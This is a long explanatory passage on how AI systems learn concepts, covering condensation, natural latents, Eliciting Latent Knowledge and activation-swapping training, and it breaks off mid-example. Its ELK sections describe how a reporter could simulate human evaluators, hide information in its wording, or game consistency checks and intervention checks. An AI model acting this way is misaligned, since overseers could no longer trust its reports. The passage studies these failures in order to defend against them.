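According to *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026), ordinary information theory largely leaves open how conceptual representations are organised internally, because it measures only what information they preserve. For example, a compressed file can be as short as possible and still have to be unpacked in full to answer one small question.

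Demski's essay *Condensation* (2025) explains Eisenstat's alternative using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks keep the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags that name the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched, regardless of how much thinking the clerk has to do.

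A small example shows which arrangements do well. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be independent fair bits, and the two questions be *X*₁ = (*A*, *B*) and *X*₂ = (*A*, *C*). The table gives the number of bits the clerk fetches.

| Arrangement | Asked *X*₁ | Asked *X*₂ | Asked both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B* and *C* in separate notebooks | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One notebook with all three bits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook for each answer | 2 | 2 | 4 |
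| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The single notebook is as short as any, but the clerk must fetch *C* even for a visitor who asked only about *X*₁. Separate answers store *A* twice, so the clerk fetches an extra bit when a visitor asks both questions. Only the first arrangement, which stores the shared bit *A* once with both tags, lets the clerk fetch the fewest possible bits every time. *A* is also the natural latent between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

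In the mathematical version, a latent variable *Y*_S takes the place of the notebook whose tags are the set of questions *S*, and the latents tagged with a question must suffice to reconstruct its answer. For a set of questions *Q*, Eisenstat's conditioned score is

Σ *H*(*Y*_S | all *Y*_T whose tags include *S* and at least one more),

where the sum runs over every *S* that has a question in common with *Q*. The conditioning gives credit for what the clerk already has. Anyone who fetches *Y*_S also fetches the notebooks with those tags and more, so *Y*_S can rely on them. If the questions are flips of one biased coin, the bias belongs in the notebook with all the tags, and it shortens the record of every flip.

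The score can't be lower than *H*(*X*_Q), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if its score equals that entropy for every set of questions. A perfect condensation is the best arrangement whatever visitors tend to ask, so nobody has to estimate how common each question is.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. For example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent fair bits, and let *X*₃ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. In a simple form of encryption, *X*₁ is a bit of the message, *X*₂ is a random key and *X*₃ is the encrypted bit. Any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third, so all three variables contain only 2 bits of information.

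If the notebooks fetched for *X*₁ total no more bits than the entropy of *X*₁, they can contain no information beyond *X*₁. In a perfect condensation, a notebook tagged with both *X*₁ and *X*₂ would therefore have to be a function of each. Since *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, it could only contain a constant. The same holds for the other pairs, so the three bits need three separate notebooks, and a visitor who asks all three questions has to fetch 3 bits instead of 2.

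Other arrangements waste bits elsewhere. For example, one could store *X*₁ with tags for the first and third questions and *X*₂ with tags for the second and third. Answering all three questions together then requires 2 bits, but answering the question about *X*₃ alone also requires 2 bits, although its answer contains only one. Demski traces the problem to negative interaction information, which means that two variables share more information when a third is known than when it is not. Here *X*₁ and *X*₂ share no information when *X*₃ is unknown, but they share a full bit when it is known.

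### What two condensations have in common

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions agree in the following sense. For any set of those questions, the latents in one condensation whose tags include at least that set together determine the latents tagged that way in the other, and vice versa.

The theorem does not match every latent individually. In the example with *A*, *B* and *C*, someone could replace *B* with the exclusive-or of *A* and *B*. The clerk always fetches *A* for the first question and can recover *B* from the two, so the costs stay the same. The theorem guarantees that both arrangements contain *A* as the piece with both tags, and that (*A*, *B*) and (*A*, *A* xor *B*) determine each other. It does not settle whether *B* or *A* xor *B* is the concept. Zhang and colleagues resolved a similar ambiguity through the mix of tasks. In condensation,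 adding a question can resolve it. With *X*₃ = *B* on the list, a perfect condensation must contain *B* itself, tagged with the first and third questions.

Perfect condensations are rare because they require every question to reveal each latent tagged with it. A single flip, for example, does not reveal a coin's bias. Eisenstat's approximate theorem therefore bounds how much uncertainty about one condensation remains given suitable latents from the other. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a condition, called almost perfect condensation, under which these bounds are useful. The condition limits the number of latents and requires that enough of a latent's questions together nearly determine it. It also requires groups of latents to be nearly independent given the latents they share. If the latents' sets of questions also differ enough, the latents of two such condensations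 should match one to one. Even if they don't differ enough, a small set of latents in one condensation still determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat states these consequences informally and has not yet published the proofs.

Eisenstat's example is a set of dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and every die contributes to many observations. No single sum reveals a bias, but a large enough collection does, so the biases form an almost perfect condensation. He calls for less artificial examples.

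A random walk, in which a position moves up or down by one at each step, is an example of weaker agreement. One person might summarise the walk by its position at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another might choose slightly different points. None of their chosen points coincide, but a few positions from one person's summary give a good estimate of each position in the other's. Eisenstat raises a similar problem for pictures, where a tree and its branch differ too little in size for the theory to separate them cleanly.

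### How the two theories fit together

Results from 2026 show that the theory of condensation is more general than that of natural latents. Given a natural latent, one can build a condensation by tagging the latent with every question and storing each answer under its own tag. The conditioned score's error is then at most about twice the natural latent's error. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents becomes a special case of the agreement theorem for condensations.

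The reverse construction, which starts from a good condensation and collects all the latents tagged with more than one question, gives a weaker result. The answers are nearly independent given this collection, but determining the collection may take all the answers except one. A natural latent could be determined from only one. For example, let the questions be (*A*, *B*), (*B*, *C*) and (*C*, *A*). Storing the three bits separately is a perfect condensation. Any two answers reveal all three bits, but no single answer does, and the three answers have nothing in common that could serve as a natural latent. The construction gives a true natural latent only when nearly all the information shared between questions is shared by all of them, rather than by smaller groups.

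A second 2026 result, on almost perfect condensation, shows that the reconstruction and independence conditions hold approximately when the conditioned score is close to its minimum. The converse needs a stronger form of the reconstruction condition. The result matters for training networks because minimising a score is much easier than enforcing a list of conditions.

### From a definition to a training criterion

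Neither theory gives a procedure for finding the latents. LeJEPA's loss aligns two views, which is an approximate form of redundancy, one part of the natural latent definition. A designer would still have to add mediation by penalising any information that the two views share beyond the representation, and that information is hard to estimate in images.

It may be easier to look for natural latents in existing data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, and then computing what they have in common. This method uses a looser form of redundancy, in which one part of the data gives as much information about the latent as both parts do. The original proof that whenever such a latent exists, a strict one does too was invalid, and a new version appeared in August 2026.

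Demski suggests two uses for condensation. The first is to treat a trained network's activations as the questions and condense them into features that people can interpret more easily. The second is to design new models whose structure resembles a condensation. Only the second is a design criterion, since the first leaves the network as it is.

In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) tried something close to the first use. He began with a tiny data set in which a coin flip chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words on that topic. Any two of the three words together contain 3 bits of information, but storing them separately takes 4 because each word also reveals the topic. The ideal arrangement stores the topic once and tags it with all three words. A linear probe recovered the topic perfectly from a small transformer trained on this data, but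 it did not supply the tags. Kirchner got the ideal arrangement by tagging each feature with the words whose identity it correlated with. Tagging by the feature's effect on the network's predictions would have missed the first word, because the network has to predict that word before it has any information about the topic.

He then used the score to compare three ways of extracting features from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder finds many directions, of which only a few are active for any input. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner converted each feature to a yes-or-no variable, tagged it by correlation, and measured how many bits the features saved over storing each word separately.

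On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving. It scored best when each feature was active for 15% of inputs, the rate at which the concepts occurred. It also came first on 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, both in a small transformer and in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight positions.

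Principal component analysis scored best in a third comparison, on prompts that listed five random words and then repeated the first. The shared concept was the identity of that word, one of 50. The sparse autoencoder's top four features each picked out a single word, so together they carry only about 0.6 bits about the identity. The principal components each split the 50 words into a group of about ten and the rest, and four such splits can carry up to 2.9 bits. The score is therefore higher for whichever method suits the kind of concept in the data, and is not just a measure of correlation.

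The experiment evaluates features, and Kirchner points out that he has not tested the agreement theorem. He suggests testing it by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting weights and checking whether their concepts match. He also has not used the score as a training loss. Scaling it up is difficult because the number of possible sets of tags doubles with every word, from 255 for eight words to about 10¹⁵ for 50.

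### Ruthenis's well-structured world model

A more ambitious plan would make the structure of a whole world model the goal of training. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes building a powerful, safe world model written in a language people can read, without an agent that acts on it. People would study it as they study a large program or a physics textbook.

Ruthenis starts from the observation that people have small working memories, yet can understand an economy or a cell by learning its parts and then combining them. He infers that the world allows descriptions made of locally simple steps. He then argues that the shortest complete description of a large and varied data set would have this form, because it would state each shared fact only once. If the process measures length in a language such as Python, it also penalizes opaque neural networks, since every weight adds to the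 length. If an unfamiliar language described the world better, its shortest definition would again consist of simple steps that people could follow.

In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis explains that developers could find the concept they care about in such a model and train a new system to act on it, instead of on an easily measured substitute. They could also use the model as a source of scientific knowledge.

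In his account of condensation, Demski points out that the shortest program that produces some data may be an incomprehensible mess, so a short description isn't necessarily a clear one. In the example with three bits, one notebook is as short as three, so length alone gives no reason to separate *A*, *B* and *C*. Ruthenis expects some of this messiness and hopes that practical adjustments will reduce it. A retrieval penalty like Eisenstat's would address it more directly.

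Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is to learn an abstraction from many samples of the same low-level variables, and he considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognise the same abstraction when different variables represent it. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells represents it. He has ideas about this problem but no formal statement. The third is to divide raw data into comparable samples, which he describes as nearly untouched. In 2025 he estimated that the whole project would take three to five years if things went well.

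### Computation, questions and intentions

Demski's main criticism of condensation is that it counts the text a clerk fetches but ignores the work of using it. A notebook containing the axioms of arithmetic would be enough to answer any question whose answer can be proved from them, however long the proof. The agreement theorems share this weakness because they show only that one learner's latents are some function of another's. Computing that function could be as hard as breaking a code, whereas Li and colleagues require a simple function before they say a network contains a world model.

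In the orbit simulations of Liu and colleagues, for example, the Keplerian and Newtonian descriptions would count as the same information under both theories, although linear probes could tell the two networks apart. Wentworth and Lorell still give an informal reason to expect natural latents in real networks. A natural latent is the smallest variable that connects two parts of the data, so a system that can pass only limited information between those parts will tend to represent it. The information is therefore likely to be present, but this argument doesn't determine what form it takes.

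Very small pieces of information also cause a technical problem. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a version in which programs and strings replace random variables. This version separates what two red squares in a picture have in common from what is specific to each, but it fails on a long random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Each bit of the string carries 0.88 bits of information, but a notebook cannot hold less than one bit, so storing the 70% figure saves no space. Gillen describes a possible repair by Eisenstat, in which the notebook with all the tags assigns probabilities to the contents of the others, and these probabilities determine how many bits each of them counts as holding.

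A designer also has to choose the questions. When Kirchner used random passages from the web, with each word position as a question, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. He attributes this to the choice of positions, since a concept such as the subject of a sentence can occur anywhere, and suggests using grammatical units instead. For orbits, the choice could decide which concept emerges. If the questions are the first and second halves of one planet's path, the natural latent is the orbit itself. If they are the paths of two planets that circle the same star but whose orbits are otherwise independent, it is the strength of the star's pull, which is closer to what Newton's law describes. Choosing the questions therefore gives designers some control, but only if they already know roughly which concept they want.

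Two related assumptions are that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Demski finds them hard to justify except by the theorems that follow from them. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the clerk could store each answer separately and would have no reason to share material between answers. Demski suggests that penalizing storage would restore the incentive to share, since separate answers repeat common material. Nobody has yet worked out a theory that penalizes both storage and retrieval.

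Even a concept that all good learners share may not be the intended one. A popular falsehood that appears on thousands of web pages is highly redundant, and two learners trained on those pages would both benefit from representing it. Adragna raises the related problem that any data set seems to contain a huge number of natural latents. Ten dogs can form 1,023 groups, and each group shares some information, so we cannot tell from the theory which groups an AI system would learn as concepts. Condensation narrows the choice, because a group needs its own latent only if its members share something that no larger group shares. Three spaniels would qualify if the other seven dogs were of different breeds, while most groups of three would not. A designer who wants the concept "dog" would still have to find it among the remaining latents.

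## Eliciting latent knowledge: criteria for an honest reporter

A network may represent the concept a designer wants among thousands of others, but someone still has to pick it out. Labels usually help. For example, a few hundred photographs labeled "dog" or "not dog" rule out most of the alternatives. But people can't supply labels for questions they can't answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this situation. In its example, the intended abstraction is whether an object is really present, and the competing abstraction is whether a person watching would believe that it is.

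### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for a person to follow. It relies on a predictor, a network that takes the camera images so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

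Some sequences produce a video that shows the diamond even though it is gone. A thief might swap the diamond for a copy, or hang a picture of it in front of the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but a good enough plan could get around those too. To predict that the video will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the trick. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They want to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

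The obvious way to train the reporter is to use scenes that people fully understand and hope that it generalises to scenes they don't. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. Let *s* be the predictor's internal state, *v*(*s*) the video it predicts, and *h* the reasoning a person uses to draw a conclusion from the video and the actions.

- The direct translator computes *t*(*s*), where *t* expresses the person's concept in terms of the predictor's own variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, *t* finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the room.
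- The human simulator computes *h*(*v*(*s*)). It ignores everything in the predictor's state except the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The table gives their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | Can people check? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Yes | No | No |
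| A thief covers the lens with a clumsy photograph and takes it | Yes | No | No |
| A thief installs a flawless fake picture and takes it | No | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can supply reliable labels, and both reporters answer those correctly. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. With 10 wrong labels in 10,000, the direct translator scores 99.9% and the human simulator 100%. In Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, the unintended solution also fitted the training labels best. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong. This makes mistakes less harmful, but the two reporters still tie.

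### Why better labels do not break the tie

More varied pictures can help a classifier distinguish a cow from the grass it stands on. Similarly, a person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose and label what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct and the observer's would be false, so training on the operator's label penalizes a reporter that simulates the observer. It doesn't penalize a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. AI assistants could teach people about further kinds of tampering, but a reporter could simulate the assisted person too. Better labels therefore enlarge the set of questions that people can check, but an honest reporter and one that simulates a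 person can still disagree on questions outside that set.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general result of this kind. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI system considers most probable. Training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator who rewards its answers, instead of an honest system, if two conditions hold. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, and the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system simulates the evaluator.

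The proof assumes that developers and system describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even when no translation is needed. But the theorem shows only that simulation is possible, not that it is likely. It also does not apply to a training method that favors some optimal systems over others, through either its inductive bias or a penalty on the network's internal computation. Christiano and colleagues looked for such a penalty.

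### Simplicity

They tested each candidate criterion by trying to imagine a predictor for which it would select the human simulator. Because they wanted a method that would work for any future system, they rejected a criterion if they could conceive of even one such predictor, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a criterion is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a method with such a guarantee exists at perhaps 50%.

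Penalising complexity, for instance with weight decay, seems at first to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from videos, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary that gives each human concept in the predictor's terms.

The trouble is that the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If *K* is the number of bits needed to describe something, then roughly

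*K*(simulator) = *K*(human model) + *K*(inference procedure) + *K*(how to read off the video),

*K*(translator) = Σ *K*(concept *c* in terms of the predictor's variables), summed over all concepts *c*.

The human simulator uses the same human model and inference procedure whatever the predictor, so its complexity stays fixed. The direct translator has no such limit, because it needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If the predictor describes the room in terms of solid objects, "there is a diamond on the pedestal" has a short translation. The translation is longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer still if it works with atoms or fields. Once the dictionary is longer than the human model, the complexity penalty favours the human simulator. Asking only about diamonds may not help, because the definition of that one concept could be longer than the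 human model.

Christiano and colleagues work through this in the Game of Life. Their imagined people observe only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as gliders. The predictor tracks every cell, so the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. The space this takes grows in proportion to the number of cells, faster than the space needed for the rules people expect objects to follow.

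Suppose, for illustration, that the human model takes 100,000 bits and that there are five kinds of object, each an irregular pattern in a square of cells. If the squares are 100 cells wide, the patterns take about 5 × 100² = 50,000 bits, and translation is simpler. At 200 cells wide they take about 200,000 bits, and simulation is simpler unless the human model has also doubled in size. The argument depends on the patterns being irregular, because if a short rule generated them, the translator could store the rule instead. Christiano and colleagues accept that the physical world has only finite complexity, so the dictionary could not grow forever. They worry less about neat layers of physics than about networks whose concepts don't match ours in any orderly way.

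Simulation may need fewer resources than estimated above. A predictor trained on videos with people in them has to model how people judge what they see, and a reporter that shares its weights could reuse that model with almost no extra resources.

*ELK prize results* describes an entry in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest that tries to exploit the fact that translation is simple for small predictors. Developers would train a series of ever larger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise only the difference between one reporter and the next. If the first reporter translates honestly, small updates might keep the later ones honest. But a predictor could acquire a second way of predicting, for example by tracking gliders as well as cells. The reporter would need a whole new dictionary at once to translate the new method, even while that method has little influence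 on the predictions. Adding a human simulator for the new part could then be the smaller change.

### Speed and early variables

Limiting computation favours the direct translator for a different reason. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so the translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to derive a conclusion from the video. This advantage might grow as the predictor does.

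The advantage disappears if imitating people's reasoning takes little enough computation. A predictor might have 10¹³ variables, and looking up the answer to a question that depends on many of them could take longer than simulating a person, whose model is much smaller. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but those could also be too hard for the predictor and so give the translator no advantage. For the criterion to work, the training questions would have to be hard to answer from the video yet easy to answer from the predictor's state. Christiano and colleagues do not rule out that someone could construct such a set, and found this criterion more promising than simplicity.

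*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, after the variables that describe the diamond, so the penalty should count against the human simulator, which needs the video. Suppose a thief hangs a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture later tears. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the tear will be visible.

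This penalty fails against a more careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It then answers earlier than the direct translator, but wrongly if the thief goes on to take the diamond.

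Several contest entries limited how many of the predictor's activations the reporter could read. These proposals fail in a similar way if the reporter needs fewer activations to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true. Giving the reporter a fixed set of activations for each question avoids this, but the predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place.

### Consistency between answers

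A person might catch a human simulator by comparing its answers across many scenes. Suppose that a harmless-looking action, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that it shows a safe diamond. People can see the action but estimate this chance at 1%. The vault also has a 1% chance of stopping the thief, which people estimate correctly.

When this action occurs, the direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault saves the diamond, and treats the two as independent. The human simulator starts from the video, which shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person would find tampering and the vault saving the diamond equally good explanations for such a video, and either alone would be enough. Averaged over the videos, the simulator reports about a 25% chance of tampering, a 25% chance that the vault saves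 the diamond, and less than a 1% chance of both. Independent events with those probabilities would both happen about 6% of the time. Penalizing such unexplained correlations would count against the human simulator.

But a reporter could start from the simulator's answers, search for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust its answers to remove them. To do this, it would need to know in which direction the human model is wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model twice the size of the human model could reveal this, while the predictor might be 10¹² times the size of the human model. Cheating this way could still take less computation than translating honestly. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honest translation a large advantage.

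A related criterion penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. A dictionary for one predictor produces nonsense with another, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video the same way. A bad reporter can meet this criterion by checking that it has the right predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. If the predictor has a short description, as the rules of the Game of Life do, this check adds little complexity to the reporter.

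### Usefulness and interventions

Many contest entries rewarded the reporter for answers that another AI system could use, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's activations or defend the sensors. The human simulator discards everything that the video does not show, so its answers should be less useful.

The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could hide information in its answers. It could encode the information in its choice of wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. A thousand such yes-or-no questions can carry 1,000 bits, whether or not the answers are true. Restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent makes this harder, but the reporter could still answer some questions either way, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. In the cases that matter, it could also answer either way about whether anyone tampered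 with the camera, since the video doesn't settle it.

Rewarding the reporter for being useful to people fails more directly. The human simulator looks at the whole predicted video before it answers, then describes a world that would produce that video if everything worked as people expect. This description would help a person predict the video better than the truth would.

Demski proposed using interventions to train the reporter. The training program would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one of the reporter's answers, rerun the rest of the predictor's computation, and have people judge whether the reporter's other answers changed plausibly. A bad reporter could pass this test by reserving a small part of the state as a signal. The smallest change would then alter that signal, and the reporter could respond by simulating a person who imagines the altered situation.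 Like probe accuracy, the result of an intervention is much weaker evidence once it is part of the training loss.

All of these criteria are informal.

### When the predictor's concepts are close to ours

The complexity argument assumes that human concepts are very different from the predictor's. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many of them may be similar. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* presents this possibility as a major reason for remaining optimism and explains what it requires.

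Accurate prediction has to require tracking the real thing, not only people's opinion of it. In the essay's example, people decide what is a tree by a procedure that a good enough fake can fool. A model that predicts what people say has to predict that procedure's output, including when it calls a fake a tree. Training the model on people's approval doesn't change this, because a papier-mâché tree earns approval too. The vault example is more favourable because the diamond's real location affects what the camera will show if the fake picture tears, so tracking that location helps the model predict.

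The translation from the predictor's variables to the human concept must also be short. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents does not guarantee this, and theorems on low-complexity bias have to assume something similar. The labels must be good enough that translating is simpler than simulating the people who supply them.

Finally, all this has to stay true as models grow, but according to the essay, the concepts of more capable models will probably drift further from ours. The essay also describes an argument by Collin Burns that honest translation must have a short description. The argument uses a list of correct answers to questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether some unproved conjecture is true. Each yes-or-no answer could rule out up to half of the remaining reporters, so a fairly short list might single out the honest one. But nobody has the list, and turning a short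 description into a working reporter can take an enormous amount of computation. A neural network that does the same job could still be very large, and a penalty on its weights would depend on that size.

### Consistency as a training loss for probes

Burns and colleagues had turned consistency into a practical training method in 2022. Their Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a linear probe on a language model's activations without any labels. It takes a question such as "Is this claim true?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, the program subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". If the probe gives the versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ of being true, the loss for that question is

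(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is smaller when the probe is more confident. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The method did better than asking the model directly on ten sets of language tasks.

However, properties other than truth can also make this loss small. The loss is exactly zero for any yes-or-no property of the questions if *p*₊ is 1 where the property holds and 0 where it doesn't, and *p*₋ is the opposite. What a typical person believes is such a property, so the loss cannot separate the two reporters in the vault. Requiring a linear probe only narrows the choice to properties that the network represents linearly. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, CCS could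 end up detecting whether a statement agreed with the character. The loss also does not determine which end of the probe means "true", so experimenters usually use the known answers to decide.

### Labels that predict one another

The best results so far come from a method that adds a second requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of examples so that the labels agree logically and the model can predict each label from all the others. For examples *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, their Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for the labels with the highest score

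α Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where the weight α starts at 50. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum that both have the label "true". Without that term, the program could raise the score by giving every example the same label.

Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the program starts from about eight random labels and improves them step by step. It picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally when the score falls, which helps the program recover from poor initial labels. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

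The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of CCS and of the same models fine-tuned on external labels. The maths task used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
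| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

In the third row, the outside labels came from one person per example, and the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. In the other rows, the outside labels were the benchmark's correct answers. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better direction for each task, so if anything they overstate its performance.

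The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because people often answer the benchmark's questions incorrectly. Labels that followed popular belief would also have been coherent, but the model's labels mostly followed the truth. However, a model that simulated a well-informed person would score just as well. Wen and colleagues also could not check whether the Llama models had seen the benchmark during training, though they give reasons to think this does not explain the results.

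Coherence selects whichever concept is most salient to the model, meaning the one the model most readily applies to the examples. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance. This is hardly a fault in the method, since nothing in the task pointed to the sun, but it means that designers get the concept they want only if it is already salient to the model.

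In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that the method worked better with larger models. On TruthfulQA, it fell moderately short of training on correct answers with an 8-billion-parameter model and matched it with a 70-billion-parameter one. They also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies with Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. With the smaller Haiku 3.5, the unsupervised assistant beat the human-supervised one.

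### Stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that such benchmarks are unusually favorable. Truth is the most salient feature in them, true and false examples are about equally common, and the model can work out the answer to every question. They built data sets that lacked each of these properties and tested CCS, prompting methods that reuse the model's own labels, and probes trained on easy questions. The easy questions were only about whether one number was larger than another, so these probes test the original plan for the reporter on a small scale.

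One experiment made something other than truth salient. It used pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and changed one of the two at random by having a character in the prompt agree with it, adding punctuation, or changing its tense. Accuracy fell most for the most salient changes. Another experiment used political statements, and the prompt asked either whether a claim was factually correct or which political side it was on. Most methods found the political side in both cases. This is close to the failure in the vault example, where the reporter says what a human would believe instead of what is true.

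In the test of unequal proportions, the methods had to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. The third test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, and a good method should give the value judgements middling scores. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several unsupervised probes, or mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, helped only partly. Christiano and colleagues had recommended a similar practical precaution, training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reported tampering.

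### Questions that people cannot check

None of these experiments used questions whose answers nobody could check, because such answers could not have been scored. Canavan and colleagues withheld the correct answers during training and used them for scoring. A reward model made for Claude 4 Opus scored the Claude assistants. Its scores measure how well the assistants meet the reward model's standard, not whether they are right about anything humans cannot judge.

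The blog-post task comes closest to the vault problem. The correct answers were known because the bloggers had stated their gender, but five annotators were right on only 60% of 100 test pairs. ICM reached about 80%. With 100 pairs, chance could easily shift the human figure by about five points, but not by 20, so the model was not simulating those annotators. However, they were less skilled than the model at a task where nobody had arranged the evidence to mislead them. In the vault, the system selects plans by how good they look, so it tends to find plans that people wrongly judge to be good.

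*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) aims to close this gap by training a language model under several levels of oversight, from weak to strong, with the level given as part of the input. The model is then asked for behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. The 2022 contest produced a similar idea, and the centre's objection also applies here. The simplest way to do well at every level in training may be to model how the labels at each level were produced. A model that did this would have learned nothing that makes its output correct at the ideal evaluator's level, for which no labels ever existed.

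## Assigning a concept to a chosen part of the network

A reporter for the vault has to find the diamond's location among activations that nobody organized to make it easy to find. Designers could avoid this search by deciding before training which part of the network will represent each concept. Interchange intervention training makes a chosen group of neurons play the role of a chosen variable. Gradient routing lets chosen data change only a chosen group of weights.

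### Swapping activations between two runs

Suppose that a network must add three numbers, and its designers want one group of neurons, *C*, to hold the sum of the first two. They first write a causal model, a small program that computes its variables in a fixed order:

*S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, then *Y* = *S* + *x*₃.

They then choose an alignment, which here pairs the variable *S* with the neurons *C*.

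To check whether *C* plays the role of *S*, researchers run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of *C*. They then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations of *C* with the recorded ones. They call this swap an interchange intervention. If *C* holds the sum of the first two numbers, it contributes 4 + 5 = 9, the rest of the network contributes 3, and the output must be 12. An output of 6 would suggest that *C* has no influence, while 9 could mean that it holds only the first number, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

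One pair of inputs is not enough. If *C* held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the output would also be 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the right output is still 12, but this network would give 13.

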